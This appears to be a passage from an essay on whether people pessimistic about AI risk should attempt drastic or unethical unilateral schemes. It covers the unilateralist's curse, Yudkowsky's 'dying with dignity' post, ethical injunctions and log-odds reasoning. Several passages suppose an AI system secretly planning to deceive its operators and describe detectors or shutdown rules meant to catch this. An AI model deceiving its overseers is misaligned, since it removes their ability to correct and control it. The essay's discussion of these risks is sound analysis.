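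The man in Shepp's story risks only his own life. Someone who takes a desperate step on behalf of humanity also risks everyone else's chances of survival, and most of those people never agreed to it. Many of them would put those chances much higher than he does, so he would be risking something they value based on an estimate they reject. Advocates of bold action can fairly complain that the AI companies didn't ask permission either, but the companies' failure to ask doesn't give anyone else permission.

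Finally, a failed plan can leave people worse off than if nobody had tried it. It might injure people, discredit everyone who shares the goal, or destroy whatever chance remained. Someone who puts that chance at 0.13% will think there is little to destroy, while someone who puts it at 15% will think there is a great deal. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried about outcomes worse than extinction, and about people so afraid of death that they would "flip the coin on condemning us all to hell."

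Even someone certain of catastrophe has something to lose, because its timing matters. If a scheme backfired and brought the catastrophe forward by one year, people would lose a total of 8.3 billion years of life.

### The unilateralist's curse

A desperate plan can be dangerous even if the person behind it is intelligent, honest and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the step's true value, so each person estimates it, and the step goes ahead if even one estimate is positive.

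Suppose the true value is −1, so the step would do harm. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone takes the step only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time, and correctly refrains the other 84%. With five independent judges, the chance that all five refrain is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them acts. With 20 judges, that chance is 97%.

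In this situation, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. That person is usually more optimistic in a group of 20 than in a group of five, even though the members of the larger group are no more reckless than a person acting alone. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders guess independently what something is worth, the winner is usually the one who guessed too high.

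Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer parallel to people who fear AI. In 1939 he realized that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German atomic bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether he had been wrong to speak.

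Their general remedy, which they call a principle of conformity, is that people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to share evidence and reasoning first, though people often still disagree afterwards. Another is for each person to ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and decided against it, which usually lowers the estimate. In one version of their model, in which good and bad steps are equally common, each of two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four people only if it is above 1.

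People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought." They might defer to existing laws and customs or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each person could choose to act only if they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. Different rules give very different results in the five-judge example.

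| Who decides | Chance of acting if the true value is −1 | Chance of acting if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen judge | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Any one of the five can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

The bottom row shows the curse in reverse. When every member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group abandons many good ideas. The majority vote avoids both problems fairly well. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

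The obvious objection is that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that people already face enough pressure to conform without a new principle adding to it. It recommends arguing instead about the specific harm an action might do. Bostrom and colleagues had raised a similar objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They replied that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. They also pointed out that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much obedience.

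One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* noticed another problem with examples like Ellsberg. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the officials who kept quiet were involved in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. Another commenter recommended that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," because a group whose members all defer to one another loses the independent opinions that make voting useful.

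Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought that society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug can usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. Markets even benefit from overly optimistic entrepreneurs. He argued that the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where such protections are missing. He thought future AI belonged in all three categories. Considering whether such protections exist seems a better guide than a general rule for or against acting alone, because a researcher can publish an unpopular theory and be wrong without doing much harm, whereas nobody can correct a failed attempt to take control of the world's AI.

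The unilateralist's curse is a particular problem for pessimists. Suppose a desperate plan would set humanity's chance of survival at 4%, whatever it was before. The plan makes sense only to someone who thinks the existing chance is below 4%. If the true figure is 15%, and people's estimates of the log-odds err with a standard deviation of 1, about 7% of people will wrongly put it below 4%. Among 20 people who could each carry out the plan independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one will think it worthwhile. That person would be among the most pessimistic of the 20 and, while sincerely trying to save humanity, would lower its chance of survival from 15% to 4%.

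People's errors are not independent, because many AI risk workers know each other and read the same essays, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, since 20 people who share one opinion are effectively one judge, but it also makes a vote among them less useful. Someone considering a drastic step would learn more from consulting people outside the field.

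AI companies have the same problem. If several of them could build a superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. An advocate of bold action could reasonably ask why only worried people should hold back. Bostrom and colleagues noted that a vote limited to people able to take an action can leave out those who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among AI companies would leave out almost everyone who refused to build the technology because they feared it. These points are a good argument for laws or treaties that also restrain the companies, but they don't make one frightened person's estimate any more reliable.

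## The warning that despair corrupts strategic judgment

The unilateralist's curse leads to bad decisions even when everyone judges honestly. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post on dying with dignity describes people who stop judging honestly because they can't bear their own forecast. In the post's second question, an imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, despite strong arguments that it can't, because if those arguments are right, "we're all dead anyways."

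Yudkowsky's answer is no. He thinks this reader has found "an escape route from unpleasant thoughts" and has begun planning for an imaginary world that is easier to save than the real one. He also thinks people rarely do this only once. They meet another unpleasant fact, tell themselves again that they are doomed if it's true, and assume it's false. Most don't notice they are doing this, let alone count how often.

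Suppose a researcher is building a tool to detect whether an AI is planning to deceive people. She hears five objections: the tool may not work on the newest models, it may catch the deception too late, managers may ignore the warning, rivals may carry on even if her company stops, and nobody may know how to build a safe replacement. Each time, she replies that if the objection is right, everyone will die anyway, so she may as well assume it's wrong. If her five assumptions are independent and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. Even if her plan would have a 60% chance of saving humanity when all five are true, the chance that it succeeds this way is only about 0.02%. A dull project that would add a tenth of a percentage point to humanity's chances whether or not her assumptions are true would be better.

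Even fairly safe assumptions add up.

| Number of assumptions | All true if each is 80% likely | All true if each is 50% likely | All true if each is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% | 0.00001% |

These figures are for independent assumptions. If the assumptions tend to be true together, the combined chance is higher, but it can't exceed the chance of the least likely one.

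In AI safety, typical assumptions of this kind are that beating China would be enough, that alignment will turn out to be easy, or that an unmistakable warning will come in time. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes a worse version, in which people convince themselves that the assumption isn't even questionable. Someone who has done that can't multiply the probabilities of her assumptions, because she no longer sees them as uncertain.

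The warning is about pessimists who turn to false hope to escape despair. One commenter suspected that even a sensible-sounding determination to win can involve "some subtle denial."

### When planning for an unlikely case makes sense

The imaginary reader has a point. If an assumption being false would mean that everyone dies no matter what people do, a person who cares only about survival can ignore that possibility when choosing a plan, because no plan would change the outcome.

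But worlds that seem doomed may still offer some chance of survival. Suppose an assumption has a 20% chance of being true. Plan A gives humanity a 10% chance of survival if it's true and no chance if it's false, which comes to 2% overall. Plan B gives a 5% chance if it's true and 2% if it's false, or 2.6% overall. Someone who ignores the case where the assumption is false will choose plan A, because it looks twice as good, and will lower humanity's chances.

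People can work on one necessary part of a larger plan without assuming that the other parts will succeed. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish defended this approach in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, an April 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that urges people to keep trying to win. He thought any workable plan would probably need several things to go right, and that it was legitimate to pick one and start, even if the others would probably not come together in time. For example, an engineer can work on ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty while thinking that a treaty is unlikely. If a plan has five necessary parts, each with a 20% chance of success, and she raises one of them to 40%, she doubles the whole plan's chance from one in 3,125 to two in 3,125, and she can see how small her contribution is.

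It also makes sense to plan for the cases in which one's action matters. A doctor whose patient probably has an untreatable disease, but might have a treatable one, will treat him for the treatable one. She won't tell the family that he has the treatable disease, though, and she will hesitate to give him a dangerous drug for it.

TsviBT reasons this way in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (August 2026). Reprogenetics here means engineering the genomes of future children to produce very intelligent adults who might find a way to avoid extinction. TsviBT concedes that this would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. But if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance of getting through 40 years without it would be 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, and the chance of getting through 50 would be 0.5%. Work that would save the world in year 40 instead of year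 50 would therefore lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point.

That figure is on the high side because it assumes that the world would be saved in year 40. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the benefit would be a tenth of a point. The essay also leaves out the ways smarter people might make the danger worse. But readers can see and correct for these gaps because TsviBT never treats the unlikely case as the likely one.

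A commenter on Ladish's post pointed out another reason the actual probability matters. A drastic step that improved humanity's chances by 2% might be worth a lot of pain, while one that improved them by 0.02% might not be. Someone who asks only which plan is most likely to win will recommend either step if it is the best one available. This does no harm in a card game, where any win is better than any loss, but outside a card game people have other things to lose.

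Yudkowsky wrote that even if it made sense to stake everything on an unlikely assumption, a person could do so only once in a lifetime. He didn't derive this limit. Another commenter on Ladish's post remembered him saying something similar and found it plausible, but admitted being "slightly philosophically confused about this."

Probability theory contains no such rule. Seven independent assumptions that are each 80% likely are about as likely to all be true as a single assumption that is 20% likely. The bold gambler at the roulette wheel needs two wins in a row, but she is still right to play that way because she knows her chance is 22% and her other options are worse. The limit is more convincing as a rule of thumb for people who lose count of their assumptions, just as someone who can't stick to a budget might allow himself only one credit card.

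### How desperate plans turn out

Yudkowsky next claimed that plans in untested fields succeed less often than people expect. He expected alignment to resemble rocket prototyping or computer security, only worse, with unforeseen problems and little opportunity to test anything in advance. He wrote that a scheme even he thought certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one somebody else thought 40% likely to work would have none. He gave no data for these numbers, which are best read as a call for people to be far more doubtful than they are.

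There is good reason to expect some gap between how promising a plan looks and how likely it is to work. Suppose one idea in 100 would work, and a planner recognizes every good idea but also approves 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, she approves the good one and about ten bad ones, so any plan she approves has only a 9% chance of working. Desperation makes this worse because it keeps her looking until something passes. Even if none of her ideas would work, she has an 88% chance of approving at least one of the first 20.

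*Optimistic Assumptions* also describes an exercise in which people had to plan the solution to a puzzle in advance. One participant, called Bob in the essay, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance of success. All three failed, and although Bob had expected surprises, he made kinds of mistakes he hadn't considered. The puzzle was a simplified game with a known solution, and participants had plenty of time to think. Still, someone whose 50% estimates are accurate will fail three times in a row one time in eight. Another participant found the right plan on the first try, and a third got it wrong but had correctly given it a low chance. The exercise shows what overconfidence feels like but not how common it is.

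Yudkowsky also thought that desperate plans usually do active harm. He reasoned that someone who defends a plan against every objection with "if not then we're all doomed anyways" will dismiss warnings that it is dangerous as well as doubts that it will work. This is plausible, but he didn't list any plans or count how many had done damage.

Yudkowsky had discussed one possible case in the 2021 chat *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. An anonymous participant asked whether it was hopeless to stir up public fear of AI research in order to slow every project down. Yudkowsky replied that this might delay AGI by three months or two years but lose a huge amount of goodwill, and that officials might conclude that their own government had to build AGI first. The proposal sounded to him like the reasoning "something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done."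 A participant pointed out that a lack of public support had probably delayed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this supported his view, because the public had rejected good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science into other countries.

Four years later he published a book that tried to alarm the general public about AI. He might say that telling people the truth is different from trying to steer a panic, or he may have changed his mind. Either way, a public campaign had looked likely to backfire in 2021 but seemed worth attempting by 2025, so even he can't easily tell in advance which bold plans his warning applies to.

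His last claim was that desperate schemes take money and people away from sounder work, by which he meant work that deals with the situation as it appears to be and would leave people better placed to use a lucky surprise. A commenter on Ladish's post compared such work to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. Tidying might help with whichever bug turns up, but a scheme built on a single assumption is probably wasted if that assumption is false.

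The damage can multiply if different groups bet on different assumptions, as another commenter feared. Ten groups might each have a plan that triples humanity's odds of survival if its assumption is true and cuts them by a fifth if it's false. If exactly one of the ten assumptions is true, one plan triples the odds and the other nine multiply them by 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, so together the plans cut the odds by about 60%. Each plan looks excellent to the group behind it because that group pictures only the world in which its assumption is true.

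In April 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that a terrible situation is not evidence that a drastic act will help, and that "being really, really desperate changes none of those mechanics." This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a plan must work because it is extreme. It doesn't answer the more careful advocates of bold action, who agree that desperation doesn't change a plan's chances but say that the plan only has to be better than the alternatives, which are worse in a desperate situation.

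### The fear of reckless converts

Several people who replied to Ladish thought that his idea of playing to one's outs, borrowed from card games, would encourage recklessness. One wrote that people facing doom tend to look for extreme strategies that "burn the coordination commons" without really solving the problem, a claim the commenter called "true-ish." The commons here is the trust that lets people who want to prevent a catastrophe work together. If one group deceives a government or sabotages a company, officials will be warier of everyone who says similar things about AI. The commenter also doubted that the approach would work for large numbers of people, and thought that a hundred people looking for outs without shared leadership would do a lot of random things that often got in each other's way.

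Joe Collman thought the comparison with games hid the main danger. A poker player who needs one more heart for a flush, with one card to come, knows that nine of the 46 cards she can't see would complete it. Nobody has a list like that for AI, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Collman suggested that anyone who adopts the idea first imagine somebody screaming at them, over and over, that they will never know all their outs.

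He gave the example of schemes to buy time. Many bad ones would look rational to a person who assumed there was no other way to save the future. People can make that assumption without meaning to, just by forgetting to ask what others might be working on or might think of next year.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) describes an advantage that came out of bad news. It reports growing pessimism about the plan its author and others had been relying on, but it answers the question in its title with a no, partly because fast progress has made the dangers easier to explain. In 2024, demonstrations of risk tended to be academic examples of people tricking a model into misbehaving. By April 2026, people could point to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was holding back from the public. Someone who had concluded in 2024 that outsiders would never listen, and acted drastically as a result,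 might have thrown this opportunity away.

Another reply to Ladish pointed out that it's much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Suppose each helpful reader of an essay raises the log-odds of survival by 0.0001, while a reckless one who carries out a destructive plan lowers them by 0.1. One reckless reader then cancels out 1,000 helpful ones. The commenter expected Ladish's post to do most readers good, but worried that "it doesn't take many" reckless readers to outweigh that benefit.

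Ladish called this a legitimate concern but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect fell far short of the mass killing it wanted, but it still killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Even a bungled attack by someone afraid of AI could destroy a great deal of trust.

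A third commenter advised against getting too clever. The commenter wrote that anybody planning a campaign of psychological warfare against OpenAI should expect it to backfire, and would do better to promote alignment research, persuade friends or volunteer for an existing project.

All these warnings rest on arguments and on the commenters' impressions of people they knew, and they don't explain why fear would distort judgment. *Consider chilling out in 2028* passes on a theory from the author's father, who thought that people who can't face their own death project that fear onto the world and turn plausible concerns into existential crises. He thought they end up caring more that the problem is existential than that anyone solves it. The author had come to doubt that mortality explained everything but still heard something similar in the desperate tone of AI discussions, while accepting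 that the underlying concern was real. The theory can't show whether a particular fear is exaggerated, since a person can be afraid of death and also be right about AI.

### Whether the warning does harm of its own

Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky that most crazy plans are stupid and unlikely to work. But he thought a bigger part of the problem was that too few people were trying to make good ones, and he worried that Yudkowsky's way of talking would discourage them. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that constantly hearing "all your plans will fail" had hurt their motivation. Ladish found the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing. He was also frustrated that people expected him to add warnings against unethical behavior, which he compared to having to tell people not to murder anyone whenever you encourage them to stand up to bullies.

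The 2021 chat shows how the discouragement could happen. Yudkowsky asked people to talk to him at length before approaching national security officials, because he could easily see such attempts backfiring. A little later he asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment research when he wasn't sure what to try himself. His request was prudent, since a clumsy approach to a government is hard to undo. But a newcomer who heard both remarks could reasonably conclude there was nothing useful to do.

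Some people reacted the opposite way. One reader of the April post wrote that it had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do about alignment, so they had decided to try to solve it. Another said it had made them realize they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. Ladish admitted that he didn't know how large the discouraging effect was, and a handful of comments isn't enough to determine its size.

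A public warning about despair reaches both people with no plan and people with a terrible one, and they need different advice. If the warning stops one disaster and discourages ten researchers, it was probably worth publishing, given the asymmetry that Ladish's critic described. If it discourages thousands and reckless readers ignore it, it has done harm. That second outcome is a serious possibility, because someone who answers every objection with "we're doomed anyway" can dismiss the warning the same way.

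## The case that a realistic pessimist should act cautiously

In his April 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky rejects desperate schemes and describes how someone who expects to lose should behave instead. She should aim for dignity, his term for gains in humanity's log-odds of survival, rather than for survival itself. She should also be truthful with herself and others, and try to leave people in a position to benefit if something goes unexpectedly well.

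Yudkowsky's main example is a warning that changes nothing. He imagined somebody at Google's DeepMind applying the methods of Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying what happens inside neural networks, to a system 20 days into its training. They find hints that the system may be planning to deceive its operators. When management asks what to do, nobody knows, because spotting such a plan doesn't tell anyone how to build a system without one. The hints could be a false alarm, and rivals are close behind, so the company carries on and everyone dies.

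Yudkowsky still preferred this to a world in which Olah had never existed and nobody had tried to read the system's intentions. He thought it would be a little better if researchers built a detector but couldn't adapt it to the newest system in time, better again if managers at least heard the warning, and better still if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, even if Facebook's researchers then destroyed the world about a year later. Everyone dies in all these cases, but some are closer than others to a world where people live, and log-odds of survival measure that difference.

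The ranking matters because alignment could turn out to be easier than Yudkowsky thinks, in some way he didn't foresee, and a company with a working detector and worried managers could then take advantage of it. He hinted that this was the real point of the post but warned readers not to count on it. He reasoned that when engineers misunderstand something basic about a rocket, it usually explodes even earlier than they feared rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. He also didn't expect frightened people to become more reasonable. He wanted readers to take satisfaction in the contribution itself, and promised that anyone who earned humanity one point of dignity would die with a hundred points of their own.

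His advice about what to say in public follows from the same hope for good luck. Someone who runs through the streets wailing about doom makes everyone who shares her beliefs look unable to control themselves, which will hurt them if an opportunity comes and they need people to listen. He suggested having the breakdown in private or with a trusted friend, but not pretending that all is well. If a group exaggerated how much hope there was to keep the public calm and its donors generous, then when the opportunity came, it would have to tell the same people that it had been lying before and was telling the truth now.

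### Which parts were a joke

The post's last question is whether the whole thing is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but then makes it fairly clear that it isn't. This confused a lot of people. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed, that the jokes were the title, which announced dying with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and the answer to that last question. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although he was speaking loosely when he put the chance of survival at 0%.

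The comment also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to adopt Yudkowsky's attitude or forecast. Some of them were clearly more hopeful. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though five volunteers may not represent the whole staff.

### Ethics and the price of failure

An imaginary questioner in the post keeps asking whether some lie or crime might be worth it. Yudkowsky answers, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." Breaking a serious rule does harm, such as hurting a victim or destroying trust, and only saving the world could make up for it. He expects the next unethical scheme to fail like all the others, so he sees no reason to do that harm. He concludes that he is relatively safe to be around, even as the world ends.

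Yudkowsky used the argument on one of the post's commenters, who thought research output was far below what it could be and imagined the people involved having free access to methamphetamine and LSD. He asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die even if it worked. He advised the commenter to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for good news.

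He thought some people see all the downsides of such schemes without prompting. When asked to rob a bank for the poor, they think of insurance costs, the risk of getting caught, and what would happen to society if everyone with a good cause did the same. Others count only the money that reaches the poor and treat everything else as an objection from outside the calculation. He told the second group to stop calculating expected value and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behavior.

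However, the argument depends on how much a person expects the scheme to help, which her P(doom) doesn't determine. Suppose two campaigners both put humanity's chance of survival at 0.5%, and someone proposes forging evidence of an accident at an AI company to frighten politicians into passing a law. One campaigner thinks the forgery would achieve nothing, so she refuses. The other thinks it would raise the chance to 1.5%, which would save 83 million lives in expectation. His pessimism doesn't protect him from the temptation to forge the evidence, and may even strengthen it, because an honest campaign that leaves the chance at 0.5% looks pointless to him by comparison.

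In the terms used here, pessimism alone doesn't protect norms. Hopelessness does, if it extends to unethical plans as well as ethical ones.

Yudkowsky more or less admitted that his restraint was conditional. He wrote that he wouldn't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that there might be an argument to have if it would. He also asked readers not to take the post as a promise to play nice. Two months later, in *AGI Ruin*, he was willing to accept a substantial risk of a billion deaths from an AI that could end the danger. So he would accept great harm to save the world, but he doesn't believe that any rule-breaking plan on offer would save it.

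That belief is a forecast about politics and human behavior, and someone can share his P(doom) without accepting that forecast. In 2026 he relied on it again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* to argue against unlawful violence. Some commenters immediately disputed the facts, citing revolutions that had succeeded by force.

The protection is also weakest when a person most needs it. If she considers 30 dishonest schemes over ten years, rejects 29 because they wouldn't work, and breaks her rules for the thirtieth, she has acted on the one that looked best to her, which is therefore the one she is most likely to have overrated. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem. His questioner asks what he'll do when, in desperation, he clings to whatever harebrained scheme has slipped past his filters. He answers that he knows this would happen to a less careful person, and that he'll choose to do something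 else. That is a good answer, but it depends on refusing to trust his own judgment when a scheme looks promising, rather than on the scheme looking useless.

Readers who accept Yudkowsky's forecast may not share his self-distrust. The questioner remarks that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem safe to be around, and Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows.

### Ethical injunctions

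In his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky had made a stronger case for keeping the rules. An ethical injunction is a rule you keep even when you conclude that breaking it would do good. His example is a ban on ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you. If such a murder seems right, he argued, by far the most likely explanation is that you have made an error in your reasoning.

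He expected mistakes partly because of how people evolved. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, also from 2008, he argued that people tend to sincerely believe they should seize power for everyone's benefit, then use it for their own. A person with this bias can't detect it by introspection, because the conclusion seems true to them. He called this "running on corrupted hardware." To protect the tribe, he proposed a rule against cheating to gain power, even when the cheating is meant to help the tribe.

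The other source of mistakes is that some kinds of action occasionally go terribly wrong for reasons the planner never considered. Someone may get away with several lies before one does more harm than the rest did good. A planner can learn from history that a type of action has this pattern, even when nothing in the current plan looks dangerous.

Suppose a serious crime for the good of humanity would help in one in every 1,000 cases where someone considers it. Suppose also that a careful person would recognize that case but wrongly approve 5% of the other 999, or about 50. If she acts whenever she feels sure, she'll be wrong about 50 times for each time she's right.

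Yudkowsky thought a person shouldn't trust a second calculation that favors robbing the bank, even one that allows for bias and nasty surprises, because the faults that distorted the first could also distort the second. He gave the example of a half-built AI. Its programmers might give it a rule to shut down if it ever concludes that it should deceive them, because that conclusion almost certainly means they have made an error in its goals. They wouldn't want it to reconsider first, since the same faulty goals would guide the reconsideration. He also noticed that people who feel they have outgrown their ethics nearly always want looser rules, though a more complicated world might call for stricter ones.

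Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any injunction should be absolute. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, that was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thanked him, shook his hand and didn't warn him. The ferry sank, killing 18 people and leaving 29 survivors. Haukelid had done almost exactly what Yudkowsky's example of an injunction forbids, yet Yudkowsky couldn't say a word against him, even though he thought Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway.

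One commenter noted that the philosopher R. M. Hare had proposed a similar view, in which people live by simple rules that an ideal reasoner, an "archangel," wouldn't need. Yudkowsky agreed that his own view was still about consequences. He thought people should ask which way of thinking has the best results, and he thought reasoning from ends to means has a bad record among humans.

### Objections to injunctions

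With 50 mistakes for each success, breaking the rule does more good than harm on average only if a success does more than 50 times as much good as a mistake does harm. That error rate is enough to justify the rule if a mistake does about as much harm as a success does good, but not if a success would save the world and a mistake would only ruin one company. If a success would add one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival, the average mistake has to subtract more than 0.02 points for the error rate to justify the rule.

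Someone who puts humanity's chance of survival at 0.01% can't expect a mistake to lower it by 0.02 percentage points, because it can fall by at most 0.01. The argument from error therefore gets weaker as the odds get worse. She still has good reasons to hesitate. A crime harms its victims whether or not humanity survives. If the odds are that bad, probably far fewer than one crime in 1,000 would improve them by a whole percentage point. Her 0.01% estimate also comes from the same unreliable judgment, and if the true figure is 15%, a mistake could lower the chance of survival by far more than she thinks possible.

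In a follow-up the next day, Yudkowsky gave another reason to keep one's word, and this one does not weaken as the stakes rise. A murderer will talk to a Catholic priest only because the priest never reveals a confession. A priest who made an exception for murderers would lose the chance to talk them out of killing again. Likewise, if people know that someone would lie to save the world, they have no reason to believe her when she says the world is in danger.

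This argument applies especially to people who work on AI risk, because they say all the time that human extinction is at stake. A biologist who would lie only to prevent human extinction is honest about nearly everything in her work, but a campaigner against superintelligence with the same policy could be lying in any speech she gives. The argument applies much better to lies and broken promises than to acts that nobody would ever trace to her.

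The theory about evolved bias also fails to explain some cases well. One reader of *Ethical Injunctions* said he would have set off a bomb in Hitler's car in 1942 even if babies had surrounded Hitler. He pointed out that this could hardly be selfish, since the SS might well have tortured him to death. Many desperate plans to stop AI would likewise lead to prison, not power, for the people who carried them out, so a hidden appetite for power is a poor explanation of the plans' appeal. Fame or a heroic self-image might still tempt people, but that is a different theory.

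The danger of surprises is harder to avoid. Years later, another reader guessed that killing Hitler could have brought peace only between the battles of Stalingrad and Kursk, roughly from February to July 1943. Before then Germany wouldn't have accepted a deal, and afterwards the Soviets wouldn't have. If so, even killing Hitler, the standard example of a justified killing, would have been too early in 1942 to bring peace.

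The economist Robin Hanson asked which rules deserve this kind of protection, since a ruler would want to add "never question our noble leader" to the list. Someone else proposed "avoid destroying the world" as an injunction. Yudkowsky thought such rules work better when they forbid particular actions than when they demand results. An AI with an unconditional order to prevent the world's destruction would do anything it thought necessary, and a person who followed the same rule might do the same.

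The historical record may also be biased. A commenter argued that people remember failed rule-breaking as proof that the ends don't justify the means, but treat successful rule-breaking as common sense, as when a government bombs a city to shorten a war. Yudkowsky conceded the point. If so, real exceptions to the rule that ends don't justify means are more common than they seem, though the commenter didn't estimate how much more common.

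People can also keep a rule in name while breaking it, so a rule gives little protection to someone who can redefine its terms whenever she is tempted. One commenter had heard shoplifters argue that taking a store's goods wasn't theft, because the store had exploited its workers and so never rightfully owned the goods. An activist with a rule against lying might similarly decide that a misleading demonstration of AI's dangers is only a simplification.

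### The trouble with log-odds as a goal

Soon after Yudkowsky's post appeared, a reader pointed out a mathematical problem with his definition of dignity. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance, which averages 0.55%. The second plan is better by 0.05 percentage points, or about four million lives in expectation.

Using natural logarithms, the log-odds are −6.91 at 0.1% and −4.60 at 1%, so the gamble averages −5.75, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.32%. The sure 0.5% has higher log-odds, at −5.29, so someone who maximizes average log-odds picks it even though it is the worse plan.

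| Plan | Average chance of survival | Chance with the same log-odds as the plan's average |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Even gamble between 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| A sure 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Even gamble between 99% and 99.9% | 99.45% | 99.68% |

The bottom two rows show the opposite mistake. The rule prefers a gamble that slightly lowers the average chance of survival when survival is nearly certain, and it is too cautious when survival is very unlikely. An advocate of bold action could fairly object that some of the caution in "dignity" comes from the choice of scale. As an extreme example, suppose a plan has a 99% chance of raising the odds of survival to 90% and a 1% chance of lowering them to zero. Its average log-odds are minus infinity, so the rule would reject it, even though almost anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's odds should take it.

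Maximizing log-odds literally would also favor ignorance. Suppose a researcher facing the gamble could learn, without giving anything up, whether the real chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%. The average chance is 0.55% whether or not she finds out, but if she expects to find out, the average log-odds fall to the equivalent of a 0.32% chance. Unless the answer helped her in some other way, a researcher following the rule would choose not to look, which is odd given the post's advice to face reality.

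The problem disappears if she combines all the uncertainty into one probability before converting it to log-odds. A higher probability always has higher log-odds, so she would rank plans the same way as if she were maximizing the chance of survival.

Yudkowsky answered by comparing dignity to betting a fraction of one's money. A gambler with a 51% chance of doubling everything she has and a 49% chance of going broke gains 2% on average. But if she takes that bet ten times in a row, she has only a 0.12% chance of having any money left. A gambler who expects more opportunities should usually make smaller bets that build on one another. He wrote that in the long term people should try to maximize the probability of survival itself. Pursuing dignity, in his view, is a way to make the right long-term policy feel rewarding in the short term, until the odds of survival are no longer tiny.

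Small improvements can build on one another in the same way. Ten projects that each double the odds would raise humanity's chance from 0.1% to about 51%. The first adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds about 17, although all ten are equally necessary. Someone who judged the first project by the percentage points it added would think it hardly worth doing.

The critic then pointed out that anyone who expects nine more doublings should already put the chance of survival near 50%. Yudkowsky instead predicted a handful of helpful projects, more bad news, and then death. If few opportunities are coming, people have less reason to save their chances for later, and a risky plan with a better average outcome looks more attractive. The betting comparison therefore best supports caution for someone who thinks more opportunities are likely and so is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky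 was.

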